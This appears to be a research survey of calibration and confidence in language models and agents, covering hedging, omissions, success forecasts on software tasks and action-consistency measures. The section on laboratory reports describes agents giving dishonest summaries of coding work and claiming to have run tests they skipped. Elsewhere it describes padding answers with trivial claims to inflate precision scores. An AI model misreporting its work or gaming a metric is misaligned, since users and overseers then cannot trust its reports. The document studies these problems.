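One way to measure calibration in a long answer is to take a trivia question with a known answer and turn it into a request for a paragraph on the subject. The model writes the paragraph without seeing the original question. A reader, either a person or another model, then gets the question and the paragraph, ignores any outside knowledge and assigns probabilities to possible answers. The measure is the expected calibration error (ECE) of the probabilities the reader gives to its top answers. If the paragraph gives one name with 60% confidence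 and mentions two alternatives, the reader can turn that directly into a forecast.

Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B to write such text in two stages. They first sampled many paragraphs per request, had a larger model summarise them into one with confidence statements based on how often each claim appeared, and fine-tuned Llama on the summaries. They then used reinforcement learning, with a reward equal to the logarithm of the probability that a simulated reader assigned to the correct answer. This is a proper scoring rule, so it rewards both informative text and honest statements of uncertainty. With both human and simulated readers, the resulting model had much lower reader ECE than one trained only to be factual, and was at least as accurate. Calibration also improved on science questions and biographies, neither of which appeared in training.

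The definition depends on who is reading, because two people may take "fairly sure" to mean different probabilities, and on which questions they ask. For biographies, Band and colleagues had no fixed questions and scored the claims directly. Even their first-stage model was more accurate on this measure than the model trained for factuality, which they attribute to the first-stage model making less precise claims. That extra accuracy would not help a reader who wanted a specific fact, such as a birthplace.

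### What hedging words are worth

Most model-written text expresses doubt with words such as "probably" or "I think". Linguists call these words hedges, and *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) traces the study of them to George Lakoff's work in 1973. Readers might learn to interpret a model that uses "perhaps" in an unusual sense if it always uses the word the same way.

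In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested for this consistency in 13 models on 11 datasets. They told the models to hedge when uncertain. For each sentence, they measured confidence as the share of resampled answers that did not contradict it, then averaged this over all the sentences containing a given hedge. On new questions from the same dataset, these averages differed from the confidence of individual sentences by 0.08 to 0.16, depending on the model. On other datasets, the difference was 0.12 to 0.29. For GPT-5 it rose from 0.11 to 0.26, so what its hedges mean on one kind of question is a poor guide to what they mean on another.

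Most models appeared to rank their hedges consistently across datasets, in large part because the ranking counted "no hedge" as a hedge. When unhedged sentences were excluded, the average rank correlation between datasets fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. For these two models, whether a sentence contains a hedge is more informative than which hedge it contains.

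When a model used a given word, its confidence also tended to be higher on datasets where it was more accurate, with correlations of at least 0.47 in 10 of the 13 models. "Probably" can therefore accompany mostly correct statements on an easy subject and much less reliable ones on a hard subject. All these comparisons measure confidence by the model's own consistency, which can differ from its accuracy. Hu and colleagues note that models often don't mark uncertain facts at all in long answers.

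### Missing claims and trivial ones

A summary of a drug's effects can be accurate in every sentence and still leave out a dangerous interaction. Claim-level confidence scores can't reveal this omission because they cover only the claims the model made. Deleting uncertain claims makes such omissions more likely.

Measuring omissions requires some idea of what the answer should have contained, and for most open requests nobody can list everything. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) describes the common workaround of choosing a number $K$ of true claims that a reader would want. Precision is the share of claims that are true, and recall is the number of true claims divided by $K$, up to a maximum of 1. F1@K is their harmonic mean. With $K$ = 20, a cautious answer with five claims, all true, has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.25 and an F1@K of 0.40. An answer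 with 18 true claims and six false ones has a higher F1@K, 0.82.

*Beyond Precision* (2026) instead compares answers with a list of facts drawn from outside sources and weighted by importance. It finds that models do much better on precision than on recall. Such lists have gaps too. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) audited 98 clinician-written notes, meant as references for judging AI-written notes, and found at least seven discrepancies between each note and the appointment transcript.

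F1@K counts every true claim towards $K$, however trivial. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) show in *CORE* how easily trivial claims can raise precision. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B to write biographies full of obvious statements, such as that a footballer is a professional player, and its precision rose from 54% to 83%. GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, reached 82% after the same treatment. Their correction drops claims that another claim already implies and favours those that are hard to guess from the subject alone. This cut the scores of the padded biographies to 36% for Mistral-7B and under 1% for GPT-2, but lowered the score of Mistral-7B's ordinary biographies only from 54% to 50%.

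Padding an answer with obvious truths also distorts calibration scores. Suppose a model makes 100 substantial claims at 90% confidence and gets 60 right, for an ECE of 0.30 and an AUROC of 0.5. If it adds 100 obvious truths at 100% confidence, its ECE halves to 0.15 and its AUROC rises to 0.81, although its confidence in the substantial claims is as misleading as before.

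## Asking an agent how likely it is to succeed

Much of an agent's work can't be checked claim by claim. If an agent edits four files to fix a bug, the user mainly wants to know whether the program now works, and the easiest way to get a probability for that is to ask a model. Its answer is a success forecast, an estimate of the probability that the whole task will be, or has been, done correctly. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues asked models to predict which questions they could answer, and success forecasts extend this to tasks with many actions. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) gives a reason for asking about the whole task instead of the current action. A long task can be solved in many ways, so it is often unclear whether one action was right, but the final outcome shows whether the task was solved.

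The evaluator has to decide when to ask. A forecast can help the evaluator decide whether to start the run if it is made beforehand, whether to stop the run if it is made partway through, and whether a person should check the result if it is made afterwards. The forecaster can be the agent doing the work or a fresh copy of the same model. It may see only the task, or also the code, the steps so far and the finished work, and it may or may not be allowed to run anything. The prompt can ask whether the work is correct or what is wrong with it.

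### A hundred software tasks

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) varied several of these choices on the same tasks. They drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems whose solutions change an average of 107 lines across about four files. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted every task. Each attempt produced a patch, which is a set of changes to the code, and the benchmark's tests determined whether it worked.

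Separate copies of the same model made the forecasts. Before the run, a forecaster read the task and explored the code. After the run, a reviewer saw the patch and the modified code and estimated the probability that the patch was correct. Another reviewer saw the same material but was told to look for bugs, edge cases and gaps before giving an estimate. All of them could read files but not run the tests.

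| Model and share of tasks solved | Forecast | Mean forecast | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex, 35% | Before | 70% | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| | Review | 73% | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| | Bug search | 61% | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 22% | Before | 99% | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| | Review | 77% | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| | Bug search | 62% | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
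| Claude Opus 4.5, 27% | Before | 64% | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| | Review | 61% | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| | Bug search | 47% | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.26 |

All three models were overconfident in every row of the table. Across models and methods, 62% of the forecasts for failed patches were at 70% or higher, while only 11% of the forecasts for successful patches were below 30%. Forecasting 50% every time would give a Brier score of 0.25, which is better than any score in the table.

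The tasks were difficult, which makes overconfidence easier to find. A model that always forecasts a 75% chance of success looks overconfident if it solves a third of its tasks and underconfident if it solves nine in ten. The difficulty of the tasks can't explain the low AUROCs, because AUROC does not depend on the average level of the forecasts. Gemini's forecasts before the run averaged 99%, so they could barely vary between easy tasks and hard ones.

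### Before or after the attempt

For all three models, the forecast made before the run had a higher AUROC than the ordinary review, even though the reviewer had more information. The differences are small and uncertain. For Claude, the 95% interval is 0.49 to 0.78 for the forecast and 0.42 to 0.67 for the review. Kaddour and colleagues call the pattern suggestive but not statistically significant. With only 22 successful patches for Gemini and 35 for GPT, the experiment could not have reliably detected a modest difference.

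The researchers suspect that a plausible patch draws attention away from the difficulty of the task. One task was to add a dark-mode setting to the web browser qutebrowser. The forecaster estimated a 45% chance of success beforehand, because the solution needed the exact name of a setting in the underlying browser engine and the agent had no reference to look it up in. The reviewer estimated 82% because the implementation was tidy and its logic seemed sound, but the patch failed.

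Results on ordinary questions mostly point the other way. Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, asked seven models for a confidence before answering, had them answer, and then asked how likely the answer was to be right. The questions covered facts, logic and mathematics. These are the results for the two commercial models, with the figure from before the answer first:

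| Model | Questions | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Facts | 0.20 → 0.19 | 0.57 → 0.61 |
| | Logic | 0.38 → 0.29 | 0.68 → 0.69 |
| | Mathematics | 0.38 → 0.32 | 0.72 → 0.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Facts | 0.07 → 0.08 | 0.66 → 0.70 |
| | Logic | 0.34 → 0.27 | 0.77 → 0.70 |
| | Mathematics | 0.19 → 0.11 | 0.50 → 0.79 |

Confidence given afterwards was better in 10 of the 12 comparisons. In the five open models, AUROC rose in every comparison, but only by 0.02 to 0.08. The largest gain was Claude's on mathematics, where its confidence beforehand was no better than chance. Working through a problem can show whether the model has a method that leads to an answer, which is hard to tell from the question alone. Kale also found that asking afterwards took 2.3 to 2.5 times as much computation, because the model has to produce the answer first.

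Other evidence on agents also supports asking afterwards. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) tested eight models as embodied agents, which carry out tasks in a physical or simulated environment. Before the run, the models generally predicted that they would complete nearly all of the task. All eight gave more accurate estimates afterwards, though these were still generally too high.

More information should help a forecaster that uses it well, as the flight search did in the booking example. So a review that predicts worse than an earlier forecast would suggest that the reviewer used the evidence poorly. The kind of evidence may also matter. In the software study, the forecasters had already explored the code before the run, and the reviewers could not run the patch, so the review may have added little beyond how the patch looked. Kale's models, by contrast, had seen only the question beforehand. The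 firmer result from the software study is that seeing a finished patch did not make the reviewer a good judge of it. The early forecasts may have done better only by chance.

### While the agent is working

Kaddour and colleagues also showed partial runs to a copy of the model at 25%, 50% and 75% of the agent's steps and asked for the probability of success. Each cell gives the mean forecast and the AUROC:

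| Steps completed | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 67%, 0.53 | 87%, 0.49 | 58%, 0.62 |
| 50% | 63%, 0.51 | 80%, 0.64 | 37%, 0.52 |
| 75% | 47%, 0.53 | 67%, 0.64 | 17%, 0.52 |

Confidence fell during 97% of Claude's runs and 71% of GPT's, but it fell about as much in successful runs as in failed ones. Claude's confidence dropped slightly more in successful runs, by 46 percentage points compared with 38 in failed ones. Stopping runs after a sharp drop in confidence would have ended somewhat too many that were going to succeed.

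The falling forecasts still had better ECEs. At the last checkpoint, GPT's forecasts had an ECE of 0.19 and an AUROC close to chance, while its bug-searching reviewer had an ECE of 0.30. GPT's ECE was lower because its mean forecast had simply drifted down towards the true success rate.

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an easier set of software problems. The agents could make up to 70 tool calls per task, and after each call they estimated their chance of eventually resolving the issue. The researchers told each agent that it was being evaluated on the accuracy of these estimates, not on its success at the task.

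All ten models were overconfident, and only GPT-4o, the weakest, became much less overconfident as it worked. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident. Early in the run, their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would solve, which improved discrimination. It then rose slowly on tasks they would fail, which brought discrimination below its starting level. Several of them discriminated much better when asked again after submitting the solution. Of the ten models, only GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1 and GPT-5.1 with reasoning switched off discriminated significantly better after submission than after the first step. Barkan and colleagues were surprised that the reasoning models did no better than the others, because they had expected reasoning training to encourage models to notice and correct mistakes.

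Claude's forecasts fell during the run in one study and rose in the other. The studies used different Claude models and tasks, and only Barkan and colleagues asked the agent doing the work. Any of these differences could explain the opposite trends, but there is separate evidence that it matters whether the forecast comes from the agent doing the work.

### Own work and other people's

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models gave higher confidence to answers presented as their own than to answers presented as the user's, even when not asked for a percentage. The difference averaged 16 percentage points when the researchers read the probability of the word "true" from the model, and 27 points when the model chose from a scale from "very low" to "very high". It also appeared on questions with free-text answers. GPT-5.2 showed differences of 8, 11 and 22 points across the three methods.

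Sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users, would produce the opposite result. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model treats having produced an answer as evidence for it, since otherwise it would have produced a different one. That would be reasonable if the model had chosen the answer, but in the main experiment they presented each of the four options in turn as the model's reply, including the three wrong ones. Confidence in the four options should have totaled 100%. Depending on the method of asking, it totaled 198% to 315% when the options appeared as the model's own answers and 135% to 243% when they appeared as the user's.

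They therefore recommend moving the model's answer into the user's message before asking for a confidence. This takes almost no extra effort, and it lowered ECE in nearly every test. But three quarters of the answers in the main experiment were wrong by design, so any change that lowered confidence in every answer would have lowered ECE. They found no clear relation between how much the confidence changed and whether the answer was right. The method may therefore correct the overall level of confidence without helping a user find the errors.

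A related worry is self-preference, the tendency of models to favour text they have written. Kaddour and colleagues tested for it on 25 tasks by having GPT and Gemini review their own and each other's patches. GPT rated its own patches higher than Gemini's (74% compared with 51%), but Gemini also rated GPT's patches higher than its own (91% compared with 72%). A difference in quality could explain much of both results, since GPT solved 35% of the full set of 100 tasks and Gemini solved 22%.

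Neither bias can be the main cause of the overconfidence. The reviewers in the software study were fresh copies judging a patch as another agent's work, and they still overestimated the success rate by 34 to 55 percentage points.

### Asking for bugs

Telling the three reviewers to look for problems lowered each one's mean forecast by 12 to 15 points. In one case, a patch for the website Open Library added a field to a list so that a search would return it. The ordinary reviewer gave the patch an 85% chance of success, reasoning that it fitted the surrounding code. The bug-searching reviewer followed the data further, found that a later function would drop the field, and gave the patch 25%. The patch failed. Searching for bugs raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52.

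There are two ways in which such a prompt can improve calibration. It can lower every forecast by a similar amount, which brings overconfident forecasts closer to the truth on average but leaves good and bad patches as hard to tell apart as before. Or it can lower the forecasts for bad patches more, which is what happened in the Open Library case. Kaddour and colleagues separated the two by measuring the drop for successful and failed patches:

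| Model | Drop on successful patches | Drop on failed patches |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points |

The prompt shifted GPT's forecasts uniformly. Platt scaling, which uses known outcomes to fit a curve that converts raw forecasts into probabilities, produced better calibration than the bug search, with an ECE of 0.01 compared with 0.30. Gemini's and Claude's forecasts dropped more on failed patches, which suggests that the search found real faults, although neither difference is statistically significant (p = 0.18 and p = 0.09).

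Despite an ECE of 0.01, the corrected forecasts are little help in judging any particular patch. GPT's original reviews had an AUROC of 0.58, and Platt scaling keeps the order of the forecasts, so most of the corrected forecasts must lie close to the average success rate of 35%. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) found the same problem with confidence taken from token probabilities. Platt scaling removed CodeLlama's overconfidence and cut its Brier score from 0.459 to 0.248, but the recalibrated forecasts were barely better than always forecasting the average success rate (a Brier skill score of about 0.001).

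Combining forecasts can also improve one property while worsening the other. Taking the lower of the forecast before the run and the ordinary review reduced GPT's ECE from 0.42 to 0.32. Taking the higher of the two gave AUROCs of 0.68 for GPT and 0.65 for Claude. These were the best of any method for those models, but the higher forecast also had the worst overconfidence. If these figures held up on more tasks, someone choosing which patches to check first would want the higher forecast, and could recalibrate it if they also needed accurate probabilities.

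Using several models was not a safeguard either. Before the runs, all three made the same prediction, success or failure, on 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of these shared predictions were correct. With the bug search, they agreed on 44% of the tasks and were right on 38% of those. Agreement between models is therefore weak evidence of success when all of them are overconfident.

### Deciding whether to take the work

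An inflated forecast does the most damage when the agent uses it to decide what to attempt. Barkan and colleagues first measured forecasts that didn't feed into a decision, using 1,140 short Python tasks from BigCodeBench. The prompt told the models not to solve the task yet and warned that a later failure would be "a very costly mistake". Every model still overestimated its success rate, though most were better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would solve from tasks they would fail. More capable Claude models were less overconfident, but the Llama and GPT families showed no such trend.

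They then offered the models paid work. Each model saw nine contracts in a row, and for each it stated its chance of success and accepted or declined. A correct program earned $1 and an incorrect one cost $1. The tasks were a mix of ones every model had solved and ones every model had failed, chosen to give a 50% chance of success. The models could see the results of their earlier contracts.

If the chance of success is $p$, the expected profit from accepting is

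$$p \times 1 - (1-p) \times 1 = 2p - 1$$

so a model that cares only about average profit should accept whenever $p$ is above 0.5. A model that states 80% for every contract expects to earn 60 cents on each and actually breaks even. A model with perfect foresight would accept half the contracts and earn 50 cents per offer on average.

GPT-4.1 learned almost nothing over the nine contracts, and its profit stayed near zero. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of those it was offered, and its profit rose. Other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more by the end. Their discrimination had barely improved, so the gain came mainly from accepting fewer contracts. Declining contracts at random would not have helped, because a random selection still breaks even. These models could already tell good contracts from bad ones to some extent, but they had made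 little use of that ability when they accepted nearly every contract.

All the models continued to forecast a success rate above 50%, even after repeated failures. Barkan and colleagues nevertheless describe the models' decisions as approximately rational given their forecasts. Each model accepted contracts quite consistently when its forecast was above some threshold, and the thresholds were consistent with wanting more money but being averse to risk. This is good evidence that the forecasts are connected to what the models do. It is less certain that the models are risk-averse. A model that accepts an even bet only when it forecasts at least an 85% chance of success may dislike risk, or it may have learned from earlier contracts that it succeeds less often than it forecasts. The prompt encouraged the second explanation by describing accepted failures as a sign of overconfidence.

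### Searching the web and running code

Agents are also overconfident on search tasks, but their confidence separates successes from failures better than it does for software patches. *BrowseConf* (Ou, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested two open models, gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-V3.1, on BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. The agent gave a confidence from 0 to 100 with its final answer. Answers with a confidence below 70 were almost never right. Those between 90 and 94 were right at most 53% of the time, and above 95 the accuracy was more than double the overall average. Asking for a confidence did not make DeepSeek-V3.1 worse at the task, as it got 30.5% of the questions right, compared with 30.0% in its developer's own report.

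The instructions probably contributed to this pattern, because they required the agent to assume that every question had an answer and never to reply that it could not find one. An agent that finds nothing then has to guess, and can only show this by reporting low confidence. If agents could decline to answer, many of these easily recognised errors would disappear from the test, and the remaining confidences would probably separate right answers from wrong ones less well.

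Ou and colleagues used the agent's confidence to decide when to try again. The agent kept its answer if its confidence reached a threshold and otherwise restarted, making at most ten attempts. If no attempt reached the threshold, it gave the answer with the highest confidence. They set the threshold on separate questions, choosing the lowest value above which answers were more accurate than average by a fixed percentage. This method requires confidence to discriminate between right and wrong answers, but not to be calibrated.

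On BrowseComp, gpt-oss-120b got 33.8% right with one attempt and 47.5% with a majority vote over ten. Retrying when confidence was low gave 52.1% with an average of 3.8 attempts. Telling the agent to avoid its earlier low-confidence answers raised this to 54.5%. Simple retrying raised DeepSeek-V3.1's score from 29.5% to 41.3%, but on a Chinese version of the test, the majority vote was slightly better than any form of retrying (59.9% versus at most 59.2%).

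The kind of tool an agent uses may affect its confidence. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, in three conditions: without tools, with tools and a prompt explaining them, and with tools after reinforcement learning on their use. To keep the comparison fair, they measured mean confidence only on questions the model got wrong in all three conditions.

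| Questions | Tool | Without tool | With tool, prompted | With tool, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (facts) | Search | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| HotpotQA (facts from several pages) | Search | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | Code | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | Code | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | Code | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.89 |

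Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, while running code made it less confident in them. Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference to the feedback each tool gives. A faulty program often stops with an error message. A search nearly always returns some text, often containing the words of the query, and nothing in the result indicates that it fails to answer the question. The model may then become more confident just because it searched.

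The explanation is plausible, but the experiment varied the type of question along with the tool. The model searched only on factual questions and ran code only on mathematics questions. Confidence on the mathematics questions also started at 0.97, so it had little room to rise. A mean confidence of 0.87 or more in wrong answers is still severe overconfidence. When Xuan and colleagues later trained agents to report calibrated confidence, the code agents still had a higher ECE than the search agents.

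Another of their results suggests that calibration depends heavily on the quality of the search. They tested agents built on the same small model on SimpleQA-verified, a cleaned-up set of factual questions, with two different search tools. Using a copy of Wikipedia from 2018, the agent without calibration training had an accuracy of 35% and an ECE of 0.61. With a commercial web search, accuracy rose to 76% and ECE fell to 0.21. If all of the error was overconfidence, mean confidence was about 96% in the first case and 97% in the second, so ECE fell because accuracy rose. All these experiments used models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, so the size of the effect in the strongest current models is unknown.

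### What the laboratories report

Some system cards, the documents in which developers describe how they tested a new model, include tests of whether agents report their work honestly. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.1 states that the model is less likely than its predecessors to claim falsely that it has completed a task. According to Digital Applied (2026), the card for the earlier Claude Fable 5 puts the rate of dishonest summaries of coding work at 4.6%, compared with 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

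These figures are useful because a user who reads only the final summary depends on its being true, but they don't measure calibration. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, admits that it could not finish 10 of them and reports the other 90 as done, each with 90% confidence. Its reports are honest, because it describes its work accurately and the checks it ran all passed. But only 54 of the 90 solutions work, so its signed gap on those tasks is +30 percentage points. Conversely, an agent that claims to have run tests it skipped has made a false report, even if its solutions work exactly as often as it forecasts.

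*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, uses "calibration" in a looser sense. It lists calibration as one component of honesty and describes it as expressing appropriate uncertainty and not guessing when confidence is low. A test of that behaviour can count how often a model guesses or declines to answer, but it does not compare stated probabilities with outcomes.

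Outsiders can also find it hard to interpret the published results. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, cited in Fortune (2026), point out that the card for GPT-6 Astra does not always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns, in a note on its alignment tests, that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". A low rate of false reports does not establish it either, because the rate may come from tasks where the agent could easily tell whether it had finished. A laboratory that already runs agents on tasks with hidden tests could measure calibration with little extra work by having the agent end each report with its estimate of the probability that those tests will pass.

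## Comparing actions across repeated runs

An evaluator can also estimate an agent's confidence without asking for it, by giving the agent the same task several times and checking how often it takes the same action. Semantic entropy does this for free-text answers by grouping those with the same meaning. For agents, the evaluator has to decide when two actions are the same, and meaning is a poor guide for deciding this.

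Suppose the agent booking the flight to London asks the airline's database for "departures before 12:00" in one run and "departures between 00:00 and 11:59" in another. The queries differ but return the same rows. Conversely, "Cancel the latest booking" means the same thing in every run, but the ticket it cancels depends on what the agent has already bought.

Ye, Aichberger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling*, tested grouping actions by meaning. They sampled ten function calls per request from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, each naming a tool and its arguments, and computed semantic entropy. Grouping the calls by entailment with DeBERTa gave an AUROC of 0.60 for separating right calls from wrong ones, compared with 0.75 when only identical strings were grouped together. This was a quick check on one model, but the difference is large. Exact matching is slightly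 too strict, because two calls can list the same arguments in a different order. Parsing the calls and ignoring argument order raised the average AUROC over eight models from 0.72 to 0.74.

### Four rules for equal actions

There are at least four ways to decide whether two actions are equal, and each can treat different actions as equal or equal actions as different. The examples come from the flight booking.

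| Rule | Treats as equal, wrongly | Treats as different, wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Same tool | A search for flights to Heathrow and one for flights to Stansted | Finding a fare with the search tool and finding it on the airline's page |
| Same tool and arguments | "Cancel the latest booking" before and after the agent buys a second ticket | "Before 12:00" and "between 00:00 and 11:59" |
| Same resulting state | Any two searches, since neither changes the database | Two identical bookings with different reference numbers |
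| Same contribution to the goal | Tickets to two London airports, if the judge doesn't know about the meeting near Heathrow | Booking the hotel first and booking the flight first, if the judge sees one step at a time |

An agent's measured consistency can depend on which parts of its actions are compared. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six models on 19 tasks for a total of 1,140 runs. On a scale from 0 to 1, similarity between runs averaged 0.87 for the tools used and their order, but 0.69 for the arguments.

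The third rule needs an environment that the evaluator can reset. τ²-bench, the set of customer-service tasks, already grades many of its runs by replaying the agent's tool calls in a fresh copy of the database and checking whether the result exactly matches the state that the reference actions produce. An evaluator could compare two runs by the same method. But the database doesn't record everything that matters. An agent that books the 7:10 flight and tells the traveller it departs at 9:10 leaves the database in the same state as one that gives the right time.

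The fourth rule needs a judge. In *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2026) used a small Gemini model to judge from the transcripts of two complete runs whether they had reached the same outcome. They checked 1,365 of its verdicts against the database. Of the pairs the judge labelled equivalent, 88% were, and it identified 93% of all the equivalent pairs. They had to leave out every pair in which both runs failed, because their database check could not show whether two failures were alike. The judge's accuracy is therefore unknown on the pairs where an agent may be repeating a mistake.

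### A judge for single calls

Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, needed verdicts on single actions. Their measure, RSD, describes how far two runs of an agent drift apart when they start from the same state $s$. GPT-4.1 compares the actions that the two runs take at each step $t$ and assigns a distance $d$ of 0 if the actions are equivalent, 1 if they contradict each other and 0.5 if the relation is unclear. RSD is the expected sum of these distances, with less weight on later steps:

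$$\text{RSD}(s) = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\, d(a_t, a'_t)\Bigr], \qquad \gamma = 0.8$$

No term is negative, so the total is at least the expected distance at the first step. If RSD is 0.1, two independent runs have at most a 10% chance of contradicting each other in their next action, and at least 80% of the agent's probability lies on one class of equivalent actions. Abichandani and colleagues also trained a small network to predict RSD from the history of the run, so that scoring a new state takes no extra runs.

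All this depends on GPT-4.1 judging the calls correctly. To test it, they had a program sort pairs of tool calls into three kinds and counted the verdicts on each:

| Pair of calls | Number | Equivalent | Unclear | Contradictory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same tool, same arguments | 1,602 | 97.6% | 0.1% | 2.3% |
| Same tool, different arguments | 343 | 6.1% | 0.0% | 93.9% |
| Different tools | 695 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |

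These high figures mostly show that GPT-4.1 agrees with a comparison of names and arguments, which needs no language model. A judge is useful when different calls do the same job, and the sorting program could not identify those cases. In the only check against human judgment, GPT-4.1 matched the labels on 29 of 30 hand-labelled pairs. With so small a sample, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be as low as 83%. Four other large language models agreed with GPT-4.1 on at least 95% of pairs, though three of them come from the same developer. A DeBERTa-family entailment model agreed on only 41.6%, which fits the poor result Ye and colleagues got from entailment.

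RSD also pairs actions by their position in the run. Suppose one run books a hotel and then a flight, another books the flight and then the hotel, and both end with the same confirmation. Abichandani and colleagues report that such a pair counts as two contradictions followed by an equivalence. The two runs did the same work, but the sum is 1 + 0.8 + 0 = 1.8, out of a possible 2.44 for three steps.

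### GraphACM, step by step

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GraphACM*, compare actions only when the agent took them from the same state, whatever the step number. Their method goes as follows:

1. Run the agent ten times on the same task from the same start.
2. Describe every state the agent passes through, including what it has learned or done so far. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, the description covers the agent's location, what it is holding, the commands available and the objects it has moved.
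3. Merge equal states from all ten runs into one point of a graph, and draw each action as an arrow from one state to the next.
4. At each state, take all pairs of runs that visited it and compute the share that chose the same action with the same arguments. A state that only one run visited scores zero. If a run came back to a state, only its last action there counts.
5. Multiply each state's score by the number of runs that visited it, add these up, and divide by the total number of actions in all ten runs.

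If $n_v$ runs visited state $v$, and $S_v$ is the share of agreeing pairs there, the score for the task is

$$S = \frac{\sum_v n_v S_v}{\text{total number of actions}}$$

In one ALFWorld task, the agent had to put a saltshaker on a cabinet. Ten runs of Qwen3.8-27B all succeeded, taking 60 actions in total and passing through 11 different states. At the start, five runs looked around and five went straight to the first countertop. Ten runs make 45 pairs, and each group of five contains 10 pairs that agree, so 20 of the 45 agree and the starting state scores 0.44. If an agent chooses each of two actions half the time, two runs agree with probability 0.5. A five–five split scores slightly below that and more uneven splits score higher, so the average over many samples is 0.5. The state after looking around scored 0.60 and the first countertop 0.80. All the runs reached the second countertop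 and took the same actions from there, so every later state scored 1.

In a simplified version, five runs look around, walk to the countertop and pick up the saltshaker, while the other five walk straight there and pick it up. If the runs are compared by position, the second step scores 0.44, like the first, because half the runs are walking while the other half are picking up the saltshaker. If looking around leaves the agent's later state unchanged, GraphACM's scores show disagreement only at the start. The sum is 10 × 0.44 for the start, 5 × 1 for the state after looking and 10 × 1 for the countertop, or 19.4. Dividing by the 25 actions gives 0.78.

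### How well agreement predicts success

Ma and colleagues tested the method with GPT-5.4-mini, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma 4 31B on three benchmarks. In AppWorld, agents write code to operate simulated apps, and in WebShop they buy products from a simulated online shop. A task counted as a success if at least half of its ten runs succeeded, so the scores predict whether the agent usually manages a task rather than whether a particular run succeeded. The table gives the AUROC averaged over the three models. Argument consistency, which Yagubyan used, was the best of the six rival consistency measures.

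| Benchmark | GraphACM | GraphACM, ignoring arguments | Stated confidence | Argument consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.930 | 0.879 | 0.857 | 0.745 |
| AppWorld | 0.831 | 0.837 | 0.797 | 0.804 |
| WebShop | 0.673 | 0.667 | 0.653 | 0.637 |
| Average | 0.811 | 0.794 | 0.769 | 0.729 |

Most of the lead over stated confidence comes from ALFWorld, since the lead on the other two benchmarks is only 0.034 and 0.020. Part of the ALFWorld lead may reflect run length more than agreement between runs. Runs on failed ALFWorld tasks averaged 46 to 48 steps, close to the limit of 50, while those on successful tasks averaged 15 to 23. The formula counts each run only once per state but divides by every action, so an agent that keeps returning to the same states gets a low score even if it does so in the same way every time. Run length alone might therefore predict success very well on ALFWorld,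 but Ma and colleagues did not include it among the measures they compared.

Ignoring the arguments hurt most on ALFWorld, where 41% to 60% of the steps were "go to" and the argument gave the destination. It made almost no difference on AppWorld, where the agents used 173 to 227 different functions. The function name alone indicated most of what an action did, and strict matching sometimes separated calls over trivial differences. Rules that compare whole sequences fail on AppWorld for a similar reason. Counting the distinct sequences gave an AUROC of about 0.5 there, presumably because hardly any two runs had the same sequence.

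The WebShop results are weak for every method. Nearly all runs search, open a product, choose options and buy, so an agent that buys the wrong product takes much the same steps as one that buys the right one. The rank correlation between GraphACM's score and the success rate was 0.25 to 0.40 on WebShop and 0.80 to 0.83 on ALFWorld. Runs were highly consistent on some WebShop tasks that none of them solved.

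### Different good routes and identical bad ones

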